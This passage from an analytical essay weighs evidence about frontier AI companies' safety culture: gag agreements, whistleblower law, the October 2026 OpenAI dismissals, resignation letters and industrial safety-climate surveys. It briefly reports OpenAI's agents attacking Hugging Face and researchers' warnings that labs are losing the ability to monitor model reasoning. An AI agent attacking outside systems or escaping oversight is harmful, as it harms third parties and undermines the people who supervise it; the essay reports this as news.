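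Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature on them. Within a week or so of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

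Agreements like these can reverse what silence means. Suppose the careless company in the example uses them to silence nine in ten of its would-be critics, and the careful company doesn't use them. The careless company now averages one public critic, while the careful one still averages four. If an outsider finds no critics, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the company is careless. An outsider who knew about the agreements could have allowed for this, but the ban on mentioning them kept outsiders from knowing.

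Anthropic had used milder non-disparagement terms. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that the company had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise it and never to disclose the promise. Within days Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements by default, and into some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could say they had signed.

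Losing severance pay is a much smaller threat than losing shares one has already earned, so Anthropic's terms probably silenced fewer people than OpenAI's. But they biased the evidence in the same direction, and Anthropic did not begin removing them until about two weeks after the Vox article appeared. Before that summer, an outsider should have discounted both praise and silence from either company's former staff.

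Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and they restrict details more than criticism. A former employee can say that she lost trust in the leadership, but often can't say which launch caused it. Her complaint may therefore sound vague because of a contract.

Current staff also need approval to publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving that October. Even an outside assessor may not be free to pass on what staff say. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo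 Research work inside the company, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Whistleblower law overrides some of these restrictions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from gagging or punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or can deal with the problem. This part of the act doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist,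 a friend or an outside evaluator.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Staff depend on the state's general labour law, which protects reports to a supervisor or public body about lawbreaking or serious public danger. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public if they reported the problem first and nothing happened, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of serious dangers even when no law is broken and would void contracts that waive the protection, but Congress hasn't passed it.

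These laws mostly protect people who report to officials, and officials may keep what they learn confidential. If the laws work well, regulators will receive the most specific accusations and the public will be left with the vaguer ones.

### Who dares to speak

Fear and resignation keep employees silent even when no contract forbids them to speak. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that keeping quiet about problems is often a collective habit. Managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best make it hard to raise problems. Their staff talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous and pointless. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many had feared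 that colleagues would see them as troublemakers.

If Morrison and Milliken are right, employees stay silent most often where leaders punish bad news, and such leaders are likely to run careless companies. That silence would lower the 0.5% in the example towards 0.2%, making a count of critics less informative.

Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) describes whistleblowing as a series of decisions. An employee has to notice something, judge it wrong, think that reporting it would help, and accept the likely consequences. In a 1980 survey of US federal employees, on which Near and Miceli drew, about 70% of those who had recently seen waste or lawbreaking told nobody, most often because they thought nothing would be done. Near and Miceli also found that whistleblowers tended to be good performers in fairly senior jobs rather than disgruntled failures. This is a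 reason not to dismiss a critic as a crank, though the people in these studies were reporting definite misconduct, and most people who speak out about AI are not reporting misconduct of that kind.

AI company staff seem to have become bolder. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a "right to warn". thezvi's *OpenAI #8* describes the letter as asking for a way for employees to act if their companies endanger safety. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Two years later, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 staff from all the major AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development.

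One signer, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies, which would mean 14,000 to 17,000 staff in total. A petition is useful because someone can at least try to estimate what share of staff signed it, whereas nobody can make such an estimate from a handful of resignation letters. But the signers asked for the industry to slow down and did not accuse their employers of anything, so the petition is weak evidence about any one company's safety culture. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never got round to it.

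Employees speak more frankly in private. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". These messages appeared in a New York Times report, carried by the Irish Times, that drew on accounts from a dozen employees of several companies. Workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed Coxon's posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

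The messages show that some staff had agreed with Coxon while saying nothing in public, so their silence had made staff at the companies look more contented than they were. The messages can't show how many agreed, because people who join a chat about AI safety are mostly those who worry about it, and "we all" might mean 30 people or 300. A sudden increase in criticism also doesn't necessarily mean that the companies had got worse that week, since people find it easier to speak up after someone else has done so without serious harm.

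### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026, and The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account.

That summer Balesni had argued for an industry agreement to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Both had dealings with Ryan Greenblatt, then of the nonprofit Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help read the logs. In early September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the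 source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later the company called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said its investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that they had published. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it never fires people for raising them. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

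Korbak wrote that his managers told him verbally, without giving details, that OpenAI had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said managers told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal and removed company secrets before sharing it. CNBC (2026) reported that both men believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

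According to their own posts, Korbak believes the underlying reason for his firing was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

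Korbak and Balesni are good witnesses to what their managers told them, but they can't observe why the managers decided on the dismissals. The managers know why, but they have a stake in the answer and haven't published the details. Employers often keep their reasons for a dismissal private, whether those reasons are good or bad. Firing three outspoken safety researchers at once looks suspicious, but Korbak and Balesni also had unusually close contact with outsiders, so an honest search for a leak might well have started with them. OpenAI said it agreed with the requests in their letter, such as preserving the ability to monitor models, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so either way.

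Contact with outsiders was probably at least part of the reason for the firings, since both men say they were told so and it fits OpenAI's complaint about sensitive information. The dispute is over whether the company would have fired a less critical employee for the same contact, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni said that part of him wished for a duller explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

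Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, though thezvi considers the agreements weaker than what Altman had promised.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says the document he shared was harmless and the company was angry because he had taken a memo about its security to the board. In early 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Several disputed dismissals are more suspicious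 than one, but a large company dismisses many people, and the cases that make the news are those where the employee had objected to something.

The effect on other staff is easier to judge than the motive. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their phones, and thezvi noticed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented. Balesni's report is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but anyone who watched three critics lose their jobs without a public explanation would probably take fewer risks, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons. Since October, silence from OpenAI's staff has therefore been weaker evidence that they are content.

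Before the dismissals, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it. Staff may complain openly because it is safe to do so at their company, so an outsider can't rank companies by counting how many employees criticize them.

### What three people said when they left

Departing employees differ greatly in how much they allege. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. He announced his departure in May 2024 with a post that said only "I resigned". Fortune (2024) then asked whether the company's safety team was being depleted, and listed him with three others who had left, one of them reportedly fired for leaking. Two days after that article, Leike gave his reasons, writing that "safety culture and processes have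 taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Leike's remark about computing power is the valuable one, partly because it bears directly on safety culture. He ran the team, so he knew what it had received, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Company records would show whether OpenAI kept the promise. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that much.

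Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 and explained why in the *New York Times*. The company had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people confide in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they tell it. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's own rules, but worried about what would come later. The decision to test advertisements was already public, and a well-informed outsider could have made the same reasoned forecast. Her essay concerns privacy and manipulation more than catastrophe.

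Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter at Anthropic, from the same week, was vaguer still. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes its most pointed line, that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most". People at a careful company feel pressure too, so outsiders need to know whether they give in to it. Leike's statement should therefore change an outsider's mind the most and Sharma's the least, whatever the outsider thinks of their companies.

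According to the same article, two key members of the Superalignment team quit in 2024 and accused OpenAI of putting financial gain above safety. That is roughly right for Leike. If the other is meant to be Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with him and left the same week, the article misstates his public position, since he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Sutskever's farewell was also incomplete. In October 2025 he testified in a lawsuit that, before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, he had sent its independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He may have changed his mind in the six months between the memo and his farewell, and much of the memo relied on what a colleague had given him. Still, his case shows how little can be inferred about an employee's view of a company from a friendly goodbye.

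### Whom journalists and campaigners pick

Journalists look for news, and an employee who thinks her company is run sensibly isn't news. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes its writer as "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone. Such a list shows only that some experts are alarmed, which was already known. This selection exaggerates companies' blame and favours dramatic statements over specific ones.

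Companies also choose which employees appear in recruitment videos and speak at conferences, and they are unlikely to choose unhappy ones. The resulting praise is as selected as the criticism in a campaign video, though the selection usually gets less attention.

The interviews with Nanda and Ladish come from frominside.ai, where the nonprofit Palisade Research has published videos of twelve people who work or worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, and it is unusually open about how it found its speakers. According to Smartmania, it approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Ladish is the only one of the twelve from Anthropic, which is too few to compare that company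 with the others. One speaker, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

The videos are still good evidence of what these twelve people think. They don't show how typical those views are, but an outsider can check this for some of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer from 1,489 respondents was a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Nanda's estimate is therefore typical and Irving's is unusually high, although only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied.

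## What staff surveys reveal about safety culture

Staff surveys avoid much of the selection bias that distorts resignation letters, interviews and leaks, and they show what share of the staff hold a view. Factories, oil companies and nuclear plants have used such surveys for decades, so there is some evidence about how reliable they are.

### How a safety climate survey works

In the founding study, published in 1980, the psychologist Dov Zohar gave workers in 20 Israeli factories a 40-item questionnaire on how much safety mattered where they worked. It included items on managers' attitudes, whether working safely helped people get promoted, whether the pace of work got in the way of safety, and the safety officer's status. Workers at the same factory tended to agree. Safety inspectors separately judged how effective each factory's safety programme was, and factories with better scores on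 the questionnaire generally got better ratings from the inspectors.

In a modern questionnaire, staff usually rate statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The most useful statements describe a conflict between safety and something else, such as "My supervisor insists on the safety rules even when we are behind schedule." Even at a careless company, nearly everyone might agree that "safety is important here", so agreement with that statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

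Researchers either invite all staff to take the survey or draw a random sample from each department and rank. Either way, they have to consider who doesn't reply. If half the staff answer and 80% of those are happy with the company's approach to safety, the true share could be anything from 40% to 90%, depending on what the other half think.

People also answer more frankly if they believe their boss can't find out what they said. In an anonymous survey, nobody can link answers to names. In a confidential one, the firm running the survey can, but it promises not to tell the employer. Even anonymous answers can identify someone if the results are broken down by team and seniority, since a six-person team may have only one senior manager. Survey firms therefore often withhold results for groups of fewer than five or ten people. This protects staff, but it might hide the results for the team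 an outsider most wants to know about.

Comparing survey answers across ranks and units is often more informative than averaging them. In *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, Judge, Mosher and Simpson quote Zohar's definition of climate as a summary of perceptions "that employees share about their work environment", and an average can't show whether they do. If all ten people on one team answer 3 out of 5, and on another team five answer 1 and five answer 5, both teams average 3. The first team has a mediocre climate, but the second has no common climate, and somebody should find out what the five who answered 1 have seen.

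Researchers often measure agreement within a team by comparing the variance of its answers with the variance expected from random answers. On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2, so a team whose answers have a variance of 0.5 scores 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, researchers often treat a team's average as a shared view if the score is at least 0.7.

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, measured safety climate in whole organisations and in the groups within them. The two were broadly aligned, and the organisation's climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate of their own group. But groups in the same organisation still differed meaningfully, because supervisors had discretion over how to apply formal procedures. If AI companies work the same way, a chief executive's commitment to safety will affect a tester's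 work mainly through how the tester's own manager acts on it.

There is no standard questionnaire for measuring safety climate. Kines and colleagues (2011) complained that researchers had largely failed to find a common set of factors behind climate scores, and that the items were generally inconsistent between measures. Beus and colleagues (2019) thought it unclear whether different researchers were even studying the same thing. So if Google DeepMind and Meta each published a score from its own questionnaire, nobody could tell from the scores which company had the better climate.

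### Whether good scores predict fewer accidents

Zohar's inspectors judged safety programmes rather than counting accidents. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of workplace safety, including many that did count accidents. They found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's shared view of its safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only about −0.14 for an individual's own view. (A correlation of −1 would mean the scores predicted injuries perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict them.) A team's shared view was therefore a much better guide than the view of one person, such as a friend at the company.

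Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) pooled 203 samples with more than 186,000 people. They grouped safety climate with leadership and social support as a "supportive environment". This environment explained differences in safety outcomes more consistently across industries than the other job resources, including knowledge and autonomy.

These correlations don't show whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or the reverse. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before. Safety climate correlated at about −0.24 with later injuries and about −0.29 with earlier ones. Injuries predicted climate somewhat better than climate predicted injuries, presumably because people who have recently seen a colleague get hurt think less of their employer's precautions. They also found that climate scores predicted injuries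 less well over longer periods, and that the best predictor was how committed staff thought management was to safety.

To show how strong these correlations are, the table gives roughly how often, in a random pair of workplaces, the one with the better score would have fewer injuries. If scores and injuries were unrelated, this would happen half the time. The figures assume that scores and injury rates both follow bell curves, which real injury rates only approximate.

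| What the researchers compared | Correlation | How often the better score goes with fewer injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One person's view of the climate and that person's accidents | −0.14 | 54% |
| An organisation's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 58% |
| A group's shared view and its accidents | −0.39 | 63% |

The researchers also corrected these correlations for measurement error, so real questionnaires would predict slightly less accurately. An insurer with thousands of customers could profit from being right 58% of the time, but that accuracy is little help to someone deciding whether to trust one company.

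In *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, Cooper and Phillips (2004) found links between safety climate scores and how safely people behaved. But they warned that the path from climate to behaviour to accidents was less clear-cut than people assumed.

Most of this evidence is about fairly common injuries, such as cuts, falls and crushed fingers. Nuclear plants are a closer comparison for anyone worried about catastrophe, because their worst accidents are extremely rare. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) analysed a survey of almost 2,900 people at nearly all the nuclear power plants in the United States. Because there were no meltdowns to study, they compared the survey scores with other signs of trouble, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's assessments. Plants with better scores did better on several of these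 measures in the same year, but the scores were less consistently linked to performance the following year.

Nobody knows whether the plants with the worst scores were closer to a meltdown. A decade later, Steijn (2024) wrote that science had not yet definitively established whether safety culture and performance are related. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary injuries but right about disasters.

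### The Snorre A blowout

The best-known case against safety surveys comes from Snorre A, a floating oil platform in the Norwegian North Sea. Researchers surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, the year the oil company Statoil took over running the field, and got favourable results. On 28 November 2004, the crew lost control of a well and gas began rising from the seabed. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compares the survey with two investigations of the incident to see whether the survey had given any warning. He also published a journal article on the comparison in 2009.

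According to Equinor Industriminne, a website on the history of Statoil (now Equinor), drillers working on the well in the mid-1990s dealt with a stuck drill string and a hole in the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well. The operator found further damage in December 2003 and shut the well down. Eleven months later, the crew was pulling an extra length of casing out of it. Statoil (2005) explained that this caused suction, like pulling the plunger of a syringe, and drew gas from the reservoir into the well. The gas escaped through a worn outer casing into the rock and came out at the seabed, below a platform with about 200 people on it.

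Nobody was hurt in the Snorre A gas blowout. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. They blame the blowout on a business culture that had made safety-critical work part of its drive to optimise performance. TerraDaily (2005) reported that Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority had found "serious failings and inadequacies" in how Statoil had planned and drilled wells, and had called the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf.

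Statoil's first inquiry blamed inadequate planning, a poor appreciation of the risk and a failure to follow the company's own governing documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* (2005). Statoil and a research unit linked to a Norwegian university then carried out a deeper analysis of the organisation behind these errors. Its main conclusions, listed in Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), were that the Snorre organisation had not worked in a systematic, planned way, that changes to it had left people unclear about who was responsible for what, and that it had not sufficiently welcomed "professional objections and critical questions", which weakened the safety barriers. A climate survey ought to have detected whether staff found it hard to object to a risky plan.

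One explanation is that the survey asked the wrong people. It covered the platform, but much of a well's planning happens onshore. The offshore workers might have had a good climate of their own without knowing how carefully anyone had planned the next job. Another is that the organisation got worse in the year or so after the survey. The investigators also knew about the blowout, and people who know about a disaster easily see a bad culture in what came before it. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian oil regulation, warns that investigators who blame culture may stop looking for other causes too soon.

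Antonsen's case shows that a favourable survey doesn't rule out a near-disaster, but it is weak evidence that surveys are useless. Imagine that 900 of 1,000 platforms get favourable surveys and 1% of those have a blowout, while 3% of the 100 platforms with bad surveys do. Platforms with bad surveys are three times as likely to have a blowout, so the surveys are quite informative. Yet nine of the twelve blowouts would happen on platforms with favourable surveys. Someone could write a damning article about any of those nine, but nobody would write about the 891 platforms that had favourable surveys and no blowout.

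### The helicopter and the light post

A second case has the same problem but more revealing details. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022) describes a survey that Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker carried out in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

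For each of 28 topics, the questionnaire gave respondents five descriptions of behaviour in random order and asked which best matched their squadron. The descriptions ranged from a reckless culture to a very mature one, but they were not labelled. Of the 31 people who replied, 87% said everyone had the authority to judge safety for themselves and act on it. About half said safety was inseparable from every part of their job, and half said they routinely shared their mistakes.

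On the day of the accident, the crew thought their assigned parking spot was too tight and decided to park somewhere else. The marshaller guiding them walked off in irritation, which irritated the co-pilot. The crew carried on without a marshaller. The co-pilot noticed the light post but decided not to mention it because it seemed far enough away. Investigators criticised the crew's communication and their departures from standard procedure.

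Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey had little predictive value, and that any it had was inverse, meaning that the squadron's apparent strengths caused the accident. One accident is weak evidence for this, since even a squadron with an excellent safety culture will have one occasionally. To make the comparison, the researchers also had to match each of the investigators' findings to a level of maturity, and some of the matches are odd. For instance, they treated the air force's obligation to comply with military aviation requirements as evidence about how the squadron handled rule-breaking.

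Asked in the survey what happens after someone writes a safety report, 39% of respondents said that nothing changes, which was the most common answer. The investigators later found that a helicopter from the same air force had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. Someone who looked only at the squadron's overall maturity level would have missed the warning in this answer, the most useful in the survey.

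Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members (41%) replied, and 27 of them (87%) said that everyone had authority over safety. Across the whole squadron, the share who agreed could be anywhere from 36% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

### BP and Boeing

Surveys are more informative when investigators follow them up with interviews and documents. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel, which reported in January 2007, surveyed thousands of refinery workers, interviewed hundreds of people, and had technical experts review the plants and their records.

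In the panel's survey, managers tended to think better of their refinery's safety than operators and maintenance workers did. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington state had a much stronger safety culture than some of the others, so a single score for BP would have understated the culture there and overstated it at the rest.

But the panel's most important finding depended on more than the questionnaire. BP had been tracking injuries such as slips and falls, and had mistaken their decline for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. A refinery can have very few of these injuries and still be about to explode. The panel could check what workers said about the risk of fires and explosions against records of overdue equipment inspections and similar problems.

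BP also had a warning. During the winter before the explosion, a consultancy called Telos surveyed more than 1,000 people at Texas City and interviewed over 100 more. Telos reported that many workers feared a catastrophe, and that the site put production and budgets ahead of safety. The refinery's managers had this report about two months before the explosion. Unlike the survey at Snorre A, this one found the problem, but BP didn't fix it in time.

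The Boeing case shows that interviews can correct a company's own surveys. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and the results of seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews, and reported in February 2024.

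The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees the panel interviewed couldn't explain what the company's safety culture efforts were for. Some doubted that its reporting channels would protect them if they raised a problem. The panel also noticed that managers still had ways to retaliate against the engineers who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, for example through decisions about pay. A questionnaire can show that staff fear retaliation, but investigators need documents and interviews to find out who sets an engineer's salary.

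Both panels began after people had died, so they can't show that the method predicts disasters, but they show how to trace a vague bad score to a specific, fixable problem.

### What would transfer to an AI company

None of the five frontier AI companies appears to have published an independent survey of its safety culture, though it is hard to be certain. Both sides of the public argument about these companies would have good reason to cite such a survey if they knew of one, but the argument relies on conversations, resignations, letters and petitions. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes private conversations from the Gladstone report, although its title may suggest a survey. Those conversations do not show what share of employees at any company hold this fear.

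The predictive studies don't apply well to AI companies. Factories have enough injuries for researchers to check whether climate scores predict them, but nobody can do this for catastrophes caused by AI, which are the main worry. Researchers could copy Morrow's approach and study lesser signs of trouble, such as tests cut short before a launch or security failures the company already knew about. They would have to choose these signs carefully to avoid repeating BP's mistake, because a company might get steadily better at stopping its chatbot from insulting people without getting better at keeping control of its most capable models.

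Injuries have also been found to shape safety climate, so the confidence of staff who have never seen a disaster may partly reflect good luck. A survey at OpenAI just after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have produced worse scores than one in June, even if the company had become more careful in between.

Most employees of an AI company work far from release decisions, so a company-wide average could hide the views of those closest to them, which are what outsiders want to know. For example, a company might have 2,000 staff, 60 of whom test models for dangerous abilities or help decide on launches. If 40% of those 60 think the company puts safety first, and 90% of everyone else thinks so, the company can truthfully announce a score of 88.5%. A better survey would report the 60 employees' answers separately. It would also offer "I don't know" as an answer to questions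 about launches, because otherwise employees who don't work on them, such as an engineer who improves the chatbot's French, have to guess.

Survey questions should cover events as well as attitudes. Researchers could ask employees whether anyone on their team has shortened a safety test in the past six months to meet a deadline, or has raised a concern and heard nothing back. General goodwill towards colleagues is less likely to inflate these answers, and an investigator could check some of them against records.

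Anonymity would be harder to achieve at an AI company than in a refinery. Testing teams can be small, and an employee with an unusual worry may be recognisable from a single comment. Staff who fear for their jobs or shares may not trust their employer's promise of anonymity. An outside body could help by running the survey, holding the raw answers itself and publishing the results even if the company objects. If it used the same questionnaire at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, outsiders could compare the companies.

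Survey scores would become less informative if executives' bonuses depended on them, because managers could raise them most easily by telling their teams that bad results would hurt everyone. Aviation organisations have had far more practice at assessing safety culture than AI companies, yet the FAA's *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation* warns that they may not be equipped to develop good assessment methods or to use the results to improve their culture.

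### "82% of AI workers stay quiet"

In October 2026, the commercial firm Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers on its blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of those surveyed had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. People may well quote this figure as evidence that frontier AI companies silence their staff.

The survey's question was broader than the headline. The 82% had kept quiet about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. That would include a salesman who thought a slide exaggerated how well the product summarised emails. The question also seems to have set no time limit, though 54% said they had kept quiet more than once.

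The 82% figure is close to the 85% that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found in interviews with employees in ordinary industries. Their questions were different and their sample was small, but most people in most jobs have probably kept quiet about something. If so, the 82% is weak evidence about AI companies in particular.

The term "AI workers" could cover researchers at Google DeepMind, but also people who add chatbots to shopping websites. If Jasmine Wang's estimate of staff numbers is roughly right, a broad sample of people who work on AI might include hardly any from frontier AI companies. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* has a very similar headline but is about employees who use AI tools in their jobs. The survey behind it came from Writer, which sells an AI platform to businesses.

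Recruitment could change the result as much as the choice of population. If people who had kept quiet were three times as likely to answer a survey about keeping quiet, they would make up 82% of respondents even if they were only about 60% of the people invited. Anyone quoting Movchan's figure should find out how the survey's respondents were recruited and how many people declined.

They should also find out who paid for the survey. Even without a paying client, an agency can benefit from press coverage of its research, and "82% stay silent" is more likely to get coverage than "most people sometimes hold their tongue". That is a reason to read the survey questions before repeating the results, though it is not evidence that Movchan did anything wrong.

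Mousicos reports that 42% blamed their silence on fear of an industry blacklist and 40% on fear of losing equity. Her wording suggests that these are percentages of the people who had stayed silent. If so, they amount to about 34% and 33% of everyone surveyed.

The survey also found that 72% would personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Wang guessed that at most about a tenth of staff at frontier AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, even though it asked for less. Movchan may have surveyed a different kind of worker, or many people who would support a pause in a survey may be unwilling to sign a public call for one.

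## What motivated reasoning is and how strong the evidence for it is

An anonymous survey removes most reasons to lie, but it records only what staff believe, and people sometimes believe things partly because they want to. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The best-known account of how it works is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. In Kunda's account, people with such a motive look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they find one.

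The wish affects which reasons they find. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her good marks than her bad ones and come up with a theory about why her personality suits her to study. Her memories can all be accurate, but she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she might have reached the opposite view if she had wanted to. Kunda concluded that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits", and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike.

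If she was right, vague questions leave the most room for wishful answers. A student with mixed marks can think of herself as brilliant more easily than one who has failed every exam. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote in 1991 that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Almost any claim passes the first test, because people can nearly always find something in its favour.

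### Lies, incentives and prior beliefs

A liar knows the truth and hides it, whereas a motivated reasoner believes what she says. Checking her sincerity therefore won't reveal the problem.

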